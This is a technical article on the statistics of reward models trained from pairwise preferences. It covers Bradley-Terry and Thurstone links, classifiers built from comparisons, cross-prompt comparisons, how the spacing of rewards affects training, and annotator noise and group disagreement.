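With coin tosses, the win rates are 70%, 70% and 90%. From the first two, the Bradley-Terry model would predict 84.5% for the third, and Thurstone's model would predict 85.3%. Telling 84.5% from 90% takes a few hundred comparisons of the same pair, and reward-model datasets rarely contain that many.

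Feng and colleagues' discarding rule fails the check as well, although it does have a link function of its own. If each example has the score

s = arctan((2η − 1)/√3),

then x beats x′ with probability

½ + tan(s − s′)/(2√3).

For posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are 0.43 and −0.43, and the formula gives 83.9%, which matches odds of 5.2. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these unmodified pairs can only give the closest approximation, even with unlimited data.

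### Perfect order: scores without a limit

If the labeller always picks the example with the higher η, a model can put every pair in the right order. The Bradley-Terry loss for such a pair, ln(1 + e^(−gap)), falls as the gap between the scores widens. Doubling all the scores therefore lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimise it.

Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, from a 1957 paper by Ford. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Under a perfect order, the top item never loses, so the condition fails. With the other rules, every comment on the forum sometimes beats every other, so the condition holds once there are enough comparisons.

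Separate scores for responses that appear in only one comparison also grow without limit, but more data can help in that case. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that the estimates converge to the true rewards if the Bradley-Terry model is true and the same responses are compared repeatedly. If the labeller always orders responses perfectly, extra data cannot help. In practice, training stops before the scores grow very large. If two comments have separate scores and the gap between them is already large, ten times as many steps of gradient descent add only about 2.3 to it. The size of the gap then depends more on how long training ran than on the comments.

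The order itself is still useful. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis show in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* that putting two examples in the wrong order adds |η − η′| to the ranking risk. Swapping B and C adds 0.15, while swapping A and E adds 0.85. Perfectly ordered comparisons don't record this difference, so they provide no basis for deciding which mistakes are most important to avoid when a model can't get every pair right.

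A labeller who always picks the item that seems better still reveals how far apart the items are in quality, if their impression of each item varies from one judgement to the next. The distribution of that variation determines the link function. Sun and colleagues' derivation showed that Gumbel errors lead to the Bradley-Terry model and normal errors to Thurstone's. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that an impression follows a normal distribution if it is the average of many small stimuli, and one of three extreme-value distributions if it is the strongest of them. All three lead to the Bradley-Terry model.

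### Independent winners and losers

Most reward-model data have no hidden positive label, so it helps to have a condition that refers only to the winners and losers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar provide one in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. For a given prompt, let w(y) be the probability that the winner is response y, and v(y) the probability that the loser is y. If the winner and the loser are independent given the prompt, the Bradley-Terry model holds with the reward

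r(y) = ln[w(y)/v(y)].

The proof is short. The dataset contains "y beat y′" with probability w(y)v(y′), and "y′ beat y" with probability w(y′)v(y). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that y wins:

[w(y)/v(y)] / [w(y′)/v(y′)] = e^(r(y) − r(y′)).

In the special case of mixed pairs, the winner is a random positive and the loser a random negative, so the reward is ln(p+/p-), where p+ and p- are the densities of the two classes. By Bayes' rule, this equals logit η minus logit π+, which is the same reward as before except for a constant.

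The converse is weaker, because win probabilities can follow the Bradley-Terry model even when the winners and losers in the actual data depend on each other. In a matched case-control study, for example, a case and control of the same age resemble each other, so they aren't independent across the whole study, yet the Bradley-Terry formula still holds. But whenever the model holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same win probabilities. To build one, we can draw losers from any distribution that covers all the responses, and draw winners in proportion to that distribution times e^r, where r is the reward.

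Developers can make the responses in a pair independent on purpose. For example, in preference data like Olmo 3's, which pairs a capable model's response with a much worse model's, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly if the two models write their responses separately. The reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the capable model is than the worse one to write that response. It measures which model a response resembles, so it measures quality only as well as the difference between the two models does.

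Independence is doubtful when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong. They suggest standard statistical tests for independence, but acknowledge that these may be hard to apply to data as complex as text.

Many different choices of losers lead to the same reward, but some are easier to learn from. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose one. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, ordered 74.0% and 74.8% of the test pairs correctly. Training on SHP, whose pairs best covered the differences in the test set, gave 78.4%. Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs, which had less coverage than SHP's but larger gaps between the scores, gave 82.2%. Four datasets are too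 few to separate the effects of coverage and gap size from those of other differences between the datasets.

### From a reward to a classifier

A trainer can also make winners and losers independent by shuffling the losers among the pairs, as long as the original pairs were random. Feng and colleagues' estimator already doesn't depend on which winner was paired with which loser. After shuffling, the Bradley-Terry model is correct for all four labelling rules, and the trainer only has to find the constant and the cut-off.

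Suppose the fitted rewards equal ln(w/v) + c, where c is unknown. The average of e^reward over the losers is the sum of

v × (w/v) × e^c

over all examples. This equals e^c, because the winners' probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the logarithm of this average from every reward therefore removes the constant, and the average of e^reward over the losers becomes 1.

Here is the forum again, with mixed pairs only and a constant of 3:

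| Comment | Share of winners | Share of losers | Fitted reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 3.3% | 5.60 | 2.60 |
| B | 27.5% | 15% | 3.61 | 0.61 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 5% | 30% | 1.21 | −1.79 |
| E | 2.5% | 31.7% | 0.46 | −2.54 |

The corrected reward is zero for an example that is equally common among winners and losers, which isn't the same as an example with a 50% chance of being positive. The class prior provides the difference, since

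logit η = corrected reward + ln(π+/π-).

With π+ = 0.4, η is above one half when the corrected reward is above ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. This cut-off correctly flags A and B. If the winners and losers were the same but 80% of postings were offensive, the cut-off would be −1.39 and C would be offensive too.

The other rules need different cut-offs. F is the fraction of the population that an example ranks above.

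| Rule, after shuffling | e^(corrected reward) | Cut-off for the reward | On the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed pairs only | [η/(1 − η)] × [π-/π+] | ln(π-/π+) | 0.41 |
| coin toss | (1 + η − π+)/(1 − η + π+) | ln[(1 + 2π-)/(1 + 2π+)] | 0.20 |
| discarding | (π- + π+η)/(1 − π-η) | ln[(1 + π-)/(1 + π+)] | 0.13 |
| perfect order | F/(1 − F) | none that always matches η = ½ | (does not apply) |

When the order is perfect, shuffling makes the rewards finite, but they depend only on rank. Thresholding them at ln(π-/π+) is the same as the earlier rule of flagging the top fraction π+ of the population.

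*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that uses such as safety gating need rewards converted into calibrated probabilities. The formula for logit η above does this for mixed pairs. It gives comment B the correct probability, σ(0.61 − 0.41) = 0.55.

However, the correction is unreliable with few losers. Comment A makes up only 3.3% of the losers but contributes 45% of the average of e^reward. With 100 losers, the typical error in that average is about 0.24, which is larger than the 0.20 gap between B and the cut-off. With 10,000 losers, the error falls to about 0.02.

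The correction also requires the winners and losers to be independent, although the Bradley-Terry model can hold without this. If the labeller sees only pairs of neighbouring comments, such as A with B or C with D, the true rewards don't change, but the average of e^reward over the losers is 1.49 instead of 1. The correction then subtracts 0.40 too much from every reward, and B falls below the cut-off. Multiplying the average of e^reward over the losers by the average of e^(−reward) over the winners can reveal the problem. The product is 1 when winners and losers are independent, whatever constant is added to the rewards, but in this example it is 2.2.

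There are two further obstacles to applying the correction to a reward model. The model's constant can differ for each prompt, so the correction would need many rejected responses to the same prompt, and most datasets have only one or a few. Also, π+ is undefined unless someone specifies what makes a response positive. Without that definition, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and its effect on the language model, not by its raw score.

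| | Classifier from comparisons | Bradley-Terry reward model | Where they coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | winners and losers without labels | a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one | pairs with one hidden positive and one hidden negative |
| Assumption | the labeller sees the true labels and discards (−,+) pairs | the odds of winning depend only on a difference of scores, as when winners and losers are independent given the prompt | labels are independent given the features, and the positive always wins |
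| Loss | weighted losses on single scores, with weights set by π+ | −ln σ(winner's score − loser's score) | −ln σ(winner's score − loser's score) |
| What training recovers | a classifier with its cut-off | the reward, up to a constant for each prompt | the log-odds of being positive, up to a constant |
| What is missing | π+, which must come from elsewhere | the constants, and any definition of "good enough" | the constant, which the losers can supply, and π+ |

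## Can an ordinary classifier replace a Bradley-Terry reward model?

In best-of-n sampling, a reward model only has to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, so the missing constants and the size of the gaps between scores don't matter. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that any score with the right order will do, and that developers can replace the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that distinguishes winning responses from losing ones. In their simulations, the classifier usually did at least as well, except when the comparisons contained few errors. However, reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are.

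### Order consistency

Write r(x, y) for the true reward of response y to prompt x, and r̂ for the learned reward. The learned reward is order-consistent if, for any two prompt-response pairs with different true rewards,

[r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)] × [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] > 0.

This means r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. If three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 50 are order-consistent, and best-of-n sampling picks the same response with either set. The definition also covers responses to different prompts, which best-of-n sampling never compares.

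Nobody observes the true reward, so a trainer can only measure how often the model agrees with annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator picks the better response with probability ξ(Δr), where Δr is the gap in true reward between the two responses. ξ is at least one half and rises with the gap. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are special cases of this assumption.

They then link the two kinds of agreement. Suppose the model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the annotations, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 0.15. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the gaps, the model orders pairs with that gap correctly at a rate of at least

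(1 − ε)ξ² + ε(1 − ξ)².

If ξ is also at least √(ε² − 3ε + 1) + ε for all but a fraction κ of pairs, the model correctly orders at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of all pairs.

These conditions are very demanding. The last figure can be better than chance only if ε is below 1/8, which requires annotators who are right more than 92% of the time on most pairs. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. With ε, δ and κ all at 0.05, the model's predictions have to match 99.75% of the annotations, and the guarantee is still only 70%.

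A simpler argument gives a better guarantee. The model can get a pair wrong only if it disagrees with the annotator or the annotator is wrong, so its error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with the annotator plus the annotator's error rate. In the same example, this guarantees that the model orders at least 94% of pairs correctly.

Training on agreement is justified under realistic noise even without either bound. As long as annotators pick the better response more than half the time on every pair, the true ordering agrees with them at least as often, on average, as any other. A flexible model with enough data should therefore find the true ordering even if annotators are often wrong.

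### Winners as ones, losers as zeros

The classification method has three steps:

1. Split each comparison into two records, and label the winner 1 and the loser 0.
2. Forget which winner met which loser, and train any classifier on the records.
3. Use the classifier's logit (the log-odds it gives to label 1) as the reward.

If the classifier gives a winner a positive logit and its loser a negative one, it has put that pair in the right order. It can only get a pair wrong by misclassifying at least one of the two responses, so

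share of pairs in the wrong order ≤ share of winners misclassified + share of losers misclassified.

Lowering the classification error therefore lowers an upper bound on the pairwise error, but this bound can be far above the actual pairwise error. Suppose annotators always pick the better response, and the classifier labels the top half of all responses as winners. In random pairs, a quarter of the winners are in the bottom half and a quarter of the losers are in the top half. These add up to a bound of 50%, even though the scores may order every pair correctly.

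We can expect an ordinary classifier to work as a reward model because it estimates each response's win rate. A response is labeled 1 when it beats its opponent, so if opponents are chosen at random, the probability of label 1 is the share of opponents it would beat. This share rises with the true reward as long as better responses are more likely to win, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

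The size of the gaps does change. In this example, the Bradley-Terry model is true and the opponents have rewards of −2, 0 and 2 equally often.

| True reward | Win rate | Classifier's logit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 21% | −1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 79% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 95% | 3.02 |

Equal steps of 2 in the true reward become steps of 1.31, 1.31 and 1.71 in the classifier's score. Averaging over opponents never widens the gap between two responses, and it shrinks gaps most among typical responses.

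Sun and colleagues prove that the logit is at least the true reward minus a constant, the logarithm of the opponents' average e^r. The constant here is 1.04, so a response with a reward of 4 must have a logit of at least 2.96. This lower limit doesn't guarantee that the logits put responses in the same order as their rewards, although *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses a classifier's logit as a reward to guide a language model's reasoning, lists order preservation as a corollary of the inequality. The order is preserved because a response's win rate rises with its reward, and the classifier estimates a win rate only if its labels come from comparisons with a common set of opponents.

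This is the same procedure that failed as a classifier when the classes were unequal, because it set the threshold at η = π+. A reward model doesn't need a threshold, and moving it only adds a constant to every logit, which doesn't change their order.

But the cut-off doesn't explain every earlier failure. The shortcut also did worse than chance on CIFAR-10 with equal classes. A developer who trained a whole language model this way might have the same problem.

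### Over 12,000 simulated runs

Sun and colleagues compared the methods on prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Each dataset had about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. The responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a version of each that had been trained on example answers from GPT-4. Each of these six models wrote ten responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt.

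Sun and colleagues simulated human annotators using existing reward models, which they call *golden* reward models and whose scores they treat as the truth. To imitate human mistakes, the simulated annotator picked the higher-scoring response with probability σ(βΔr). They varied β from 0.5 to 10, which gave error rates from 38% down to 5%, and the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. With five random seeds and three ways of choosing pairs, the study included more than 12,000 runs.

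The experiments compared three kinds of reward model: a small neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier made of boosted decision trees (LightGBM). All three took the same fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B as input. For each test prompt, each reward model selected the response it scored highest out of the 500, and the golden model then scored that response.

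| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons, β = 1 | classifiers generally better |
| error rate rises | classifiers lose less than Bradley-Terry |
| error rate below 10% | Bradley-Terry better |
| 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, β = 1 | classifiers consistently better, with steadier gains from more data |

Sun and colleagues plot the scores rather than list them, so the direction of these results is clearer than their size. Runs on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, gave broadly similar results. The conference version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), describes the classifiers as generally better. On a web page about the research, Sun, Shen and Ton more cautiously describe the classifiers' performance as comparable to Bradley-Terry's in most experiments.

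The Bradley-Terry networks did worse than the classifier even though the simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The difference must come from how well each method learns from limited, noisy data. Sun and colleagues suggest that predicting exact win probabilities may be harder than getting the order right. When annotators rarely err, the Bradley-Terry loss probably benefits from taking the opponent into account, which the classifier doesn't do, because beating a strong response is better evidence of quality than beating a weak one.

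The study is good evidence that a classifier can replace a small Bradley-Terry network on fixed embeddings. It is weaker evidence about the reward models that developers usually train, in which training updates the whole language model. Sun and colleagues also used one default configuration for each type of model, so tuning might have changed the ranking. The golden models both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the study doesn't show how well either method learns from human preferences.

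A 2025 survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, repeats the conclusion that classification can beat Bradley-Terry when annotations are noisy. But Sun co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent test.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) tested regression on ratings of individual responses, another alternative to Bradley-Terry. It used two versions of the HelpSteer2 dataset with the same samples, one labeled with ratings and the other with preferences. Regression beat Bradley-Terry by a large margin across many base models, although earlier work on models with about 70 billion parameters had found little difference. The result supports replacing the Bradley-Terry loss, but the regression models were trained on ratings, which contain more information than wins and losses, and the preference version left out pairs that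 annotators couldn't tell apart.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why scoring responses one at a time can work. It proves that reducing the average squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the share of misordered pairs. The argument is similar to the one for the classifier's bound, but it requires a true score for each response.

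### Comparing responses to different prompts

A classifier that ignores the pairing does not require the winner and loser to answer the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss does not require this either if the model scores every prompt-response pair on a single scale. Sun and colleagues therefore propose *cross-prompt comparisons*, in which an annotator might judge whether an answer about boiling eggs is more helpful than an answer about tax.

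The argument for comparing responses to different prompts is that they differ more in quality. Two responses from the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good. Responses to different prompts differ for the same reasons, and also because language models answer some prompts better than others. If the average quality of responses varies as much between prompts as individual responses vary within a prompt, comparing across prompts doubles the variance of the difference in quality.

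Annotators can more easily pick the better of two responses when the difference in quality, Δr, is larger. Sun and colleagues calculate the share of correct choices when quality is normally distributed and the annotator picks the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where a larger β means a more skilful annotator.

| Variance of β × gap | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
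| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Sun and colleagues label the first column as the variance of one response's quality, multiplied by β². By their formula, the gap between two responses has twice that variance, and a direct calculation shows that the percentages match the gap's variance instead. Doubling the gap's variance from 1 to 2 therefore raises accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%, and a more skilful annotator can produce the same improvement. Sun and colleagues also prove that cross-prompt comparisons are, on average, at least as accurate as same-prompt ones if quality has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt and ξ levels off as gaps widen.

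In the experiments with 40,000 comparisons and β = 1, cross-prompt comparisons gave better reward models than same-prompt ones for both datasets and all three kinds of model. To find out why, Sun and colleagues used the golden model's scores to control the gaps:

- When both responses came from the middle of a prompt's ten, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons did much better.
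- When the pair was the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt comparisons helped less, but they did no obvious harm.

Randomly chosen pairs had gaps about as small as the pairs from the middle, so ordinary preference data may often have this problem.

Later work also supports using pairs with wide score gaps. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small language model on some human choices and used it to label more pairs of responses to the same prompt. Training a larger model on only the 30% of these pairs with the widest gap between the small model's two scores aligned it better than training it on human labels for all of them. These results come from single runs, and another reward model scored the responses.

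The case for wide gaps seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' earlier advice to compare responses of fairly similar quality. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, reconcile the two pieces of advice. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information in a comparison is proportional to

(difference in features)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the first response wins. The most useful pairs have very different features but a result that is still in some doubt. With a single feature, the information peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls if the gap widens further. In tests with two datasets and three language models, Shen and colleagues found that allowing cross-prompt comparisons made labelling significantly more efficient.

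All this assumes that annotators can compare answers to different questions as reliably as answers to the same one. The golden models compare two answers by subtracting their scores. If these models were trained only on same-prompt comparisons, as reward models usually are, the differences between their scores for different prompts are partly arbitrary. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether people could make such comparisons consistently.

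### How prompts get into the score

Cross-prompt comparisons put responses to different prompts on a common scale, which same-prompt comparisons do not. Sun, Shen and Ton liken same-prompt comparisons to matches between young footballers who play only in their own cities, so nobody can tell how they would rank nationally.

The drawback is that a response can win because its prompt was easy. Suppose the standard deviation of average quality between prompts is three times the standard deviation of quality within a prompt. Then 90% of the variance in the quality differences between compared responses comes from the prompts. Annotators will be more accurate, but mostly about which prompt got good answers, while best-of-n sampling requires ranking answers to the same prompt. Adding the same bonus to every response to an easy prompt doesn't change their order, but the model uses up data learning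 that bonus. The bonus also makes scores misleading if a high score is taken to mean an unusually good response.

A classifier trained without the pairing has a different problem when the answers in each pair respond to the same prompt. Suppose people prefer slightly longer answers, but some prompts need ten words and others need 500. The winner is a little longer within each pair, but the lengths of winners and losers overlap almost completely in the pooled data, so a simple classifier gives length very little weight. It gives more weight to a feature like politeness if that varies less from prompt to prompt. Because the relative weights are wrong, the classifier can score a polite answer higher when people would prefer the longer one.

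The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this because it subtracts one response's score from the other's, which removes whatever the two responses contribute in common. Conditional logistic regression does the same in matched studies. A flexible classifier that also reads the prompt can adjust for what the responses share, but it has to learn to do so from data.

### When the size of the reward matters

Sun and colleagues tested every reward model with best-of-500 sampling rather than reinforcement learning, which would have required fine-tuning a separate language model for each of the 12,000 runs. They write that changing the rewards without changing their order "won't affect optimization results". This is true when the reward model is only used to pick the highest-scoring response, but not in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

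The responses with rewards of −2, 0 and 2 in the earlier table show the difference. Suppose the starting model produces each a third of the time, and β, now the strength of the penalty, is 1. The trained model then produces each response with probability proportional to e^reward.

| Response | Trained on the true rewards | Trained on the classifier's logits |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 5% |
| 0 | 12% | 20% |
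| 2 | 87% | 74% |

The order is the same, but the trained model gives the best response less often. A smaller penalty could undo this change because both gaps shrank by the same factor, but it couldn't in general, since the logits shrink some gaps more than others.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of the gaps also affects how fast a language model learns. If the variance of the reward over the model's likely responses is low, those responses all get almost the same reward, which gives training little information about which to favor. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

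A reward model can therefore order every pair correctly and still be poor for training a language model. Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that improves the language model arbitrarily slowly, while one that gets nearly every pair wrong improves it faster. Their proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which isn't true of real language models. But in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with a learned reward model could work better than training with the true reward if the learned one better separated the responses the language model was likely to produce.

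Multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than 1 also raises the variance, but developers commonly normalise rewards, which removes differences in scale. The variance then depends on how the reward model spaces out the likely responses, and a classifier spaces them differently from a Bradley-Terry model. None of these results show which spacing trains better language models. The better spacing may differ between language models, since a reward model's variance also depends on the language model being trained.

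*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that adding a regularisation term to the Bradley-Terry loss made responses 40% shorter after RLHF and raised scores on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 7%. The new loss also improved the reward model's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards' size.

Some developers use win rates directly as rewards. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that generates driving videos. It produced 16 candidates for each scene, and a preference model compared every pair. A candidate's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, counting only wins to which the preference model assigned a probability of at least 85%. This is close to what the classifier estimates, but each candidate competes only with others from the same scene, so an easy scene can't raise all of the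 rewards. Clear differences between candidates also produce well-spaced rewards, even if their individual scores would have been close together. The researchers used a threshold because a win rate alone would treat a trivial difference the same as a large one.

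## What happens when comparisons are noisy, circular or disputed?

Feng and colleagues described comparisons as unanimous and accurate, but two people comparing language model responses often disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is random error, and some arises because groups of people want different things. Preferences can also be circular, so that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. More comparisons help only with random error, and even then a classifier's cut-off can be in the wrong place.

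### How often people agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did two years later. The researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

Annotators in recent studies come no closer to unanimity. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined every annotation behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, instead of the combined labels developers usually train on. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement about responses to 300 prompts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare 5,651 pairs of research reports. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence,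 gave annotators four possible answers.

| Data | Judges per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | weighted kappa 0.27; preferences diverge on 39% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | weighted kappa 0.39; preferences diverge on 24% of pairs |
| *TaP* | not comparable | nearly 80% |
| research reports | 3 | two experts agree on 71%; all three agree on 58% |
| *SocialArena* | 3 | all three agree on 39%; at least two agree on 92% |

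*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a much higher weighted kappa of 0.89 across 40,476 samples. Such figures depend heavily on which annotations researchers count. For example, the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement, but the 0.39 in the table includes them.

### Random error

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people make the same choice twice. Ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Someone who departs from their usual preference 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat an answer 68% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that two people could disagree on a quarter of pairs without having different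 tastes.

Random error also affects how we should judge reward models, because a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If each expert independently departs from a shared answer 17% of the time, two experts agree 71% of the time, but a model that always gave the shared answer would match an expert 83% of the time. The study of research reports nevertheless treats its experts' 71% agreement as a practical upper limit for a model trained on their labels.

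The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for errors that are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones. Such errors shrink the largest score gaps most. If people reverse 10% of their answers, a 99% preference becomes 89% and the fitted gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1, though the order of the items stays the same. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) addresses this kind of distortion by learning the link function, the increasing curve that turns score gaps into win rates. The method alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the curve, and it improved predictions in some tests on football, baseball and tennis results.

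A classifier trained with Feng and colleagues' estimator is more fragile, because the formula assumes that labellers never put a negative above a positive. Suppose they reverse a share q of the comparisons that the formula expects. If the classes are equally common, the classifier still cuts at η = ½, although a perfect classifier's estimated risk rises from zero to q. If only a fifth of examples are positive, the cut-off moves:

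| Comparisons reversed | The classifier flags examples with η above |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 35% | 1.00, so it flags nothing |

A trainer who knows q can move the cut-off back by calculating the new shares of positives among winners and losers and using them in the general formula for two unlabelled sets. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the cut-off.

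How quickly a reward model recovers from random error depends on two properties of the data that Pukdee and colleagues call *margin* and *connectivity*. The margin is the gap between two responses' true scores. The model orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating this gap is smaller than the gap. In simulations with 16 items, spacing the true scores more evenly while keeping their order made that order easier to learn, especially from few comparisons.

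Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the scores that the model will need later. If a dataset compares A with B and C with D but never links the two pairs, and each response has its own score, the comparisons can't settle the order of A and C. Connectivity is then zero. More generally, Pukdee and colleagues take two candidate score functions, f and g, and calculate

(average squared difference between their gaps on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over responses to the same test prompt).

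Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio for any two candidates. When the Bradley-Terry model is true, the share of pairs in the right order is, with high probability, at least

(share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

for any k above zero. The complexity term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

In the simulations, choosing losers that were all very bad or all very good lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. Among the four public datasets mentioned earlier, SHP also stood out for its connectivity to the test set, which was more than four times that of HH-RLHF despite smaller margins.

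### Two groups with different orders

Suppose 100 people compare three answers to the question about boiling an egg, and nobody makes a mistake. A gives only the time, B adds a sentence of explanation, and C fills a page. Sixty people prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40 prefer B to C and C to A.

If the dataset compares every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry training gives scores of 1.24 to A, 1.55 to B, and 0 to C.

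| | Actual share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| prefer A to B | 60% | 42% |
| prefer A to C | 60% | 78% |
| prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority would rather have A. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In this example, the hidden context is the group a person belongs to. They prove that when the data combine answers from different hidden contexts and every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a score from an old voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

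If the model predicts fewer wins for a response than it actually has, raising that response's score improves the fit. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins are therefore equal for every response. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores rank the responses by their actual wins.

Pukdee and colleagues give a more general result that doesn't require every pair to be equally common. When no set of scores fits the real preferences, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them. If p is the real probability that one response beats another and p̂ is the prediction, the distance for that pair is the KL divergence

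p ln(p/p̂) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p̂)].

Training minimises the average distance, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. In the egg example, these weights decide which response comes top. Suppose a given share of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs split the rest equally:

| Share of comparisons between A and B | A's score minus B's | Predicted share preferring A to B |
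|---|---|---|
| one third | −0.31 | 42% |
| one half | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.29 | 57% |

Nobody's preferences change from row to row. A developer could therefore change what a language model learns to say just by collecting different pairs.

More data doesn't remove the error that arises when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that followed the model and preferences that didn't, with the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for both. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to those scores in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

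B may still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. Another option is to choose the response with the highest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If 20% of users gain 10 units each from the information and the rest lose 1, the average benefit is 1.2, but training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons, because the comparisons don't record how much each person cares. They also warn that giving extreme preferences more weight could be dangerous.

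With Borda counts, people can also gain by lying about their preferences. If just over 20 of the 60 people who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall below 60% and A would come top.

A comparison-trained classifier combines the groups differently. Suppose each moderator follows Feng and colleagues' rules using their own labels, and they all consider the same share of comments offensive. The estimator then averages the moderators' risks, so the classifier learns to flag comments that most moderators would call offensive. If some moderators are stricter than others, no single value of π+ is right for all of them, and the classifier no longer follows a simple majority vote.

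Differences in taste are hard to tell from mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* attributes over 75% of the disagreements in its two datasets to individual tastes and unclear requests. Response length was a factor in 38% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of disputed HelpSteer2 pairs, and errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. But the researchers agreed only moderately when they labeled these causes, and someone with a plausible reason for disagreeing might still answer differently the next time.

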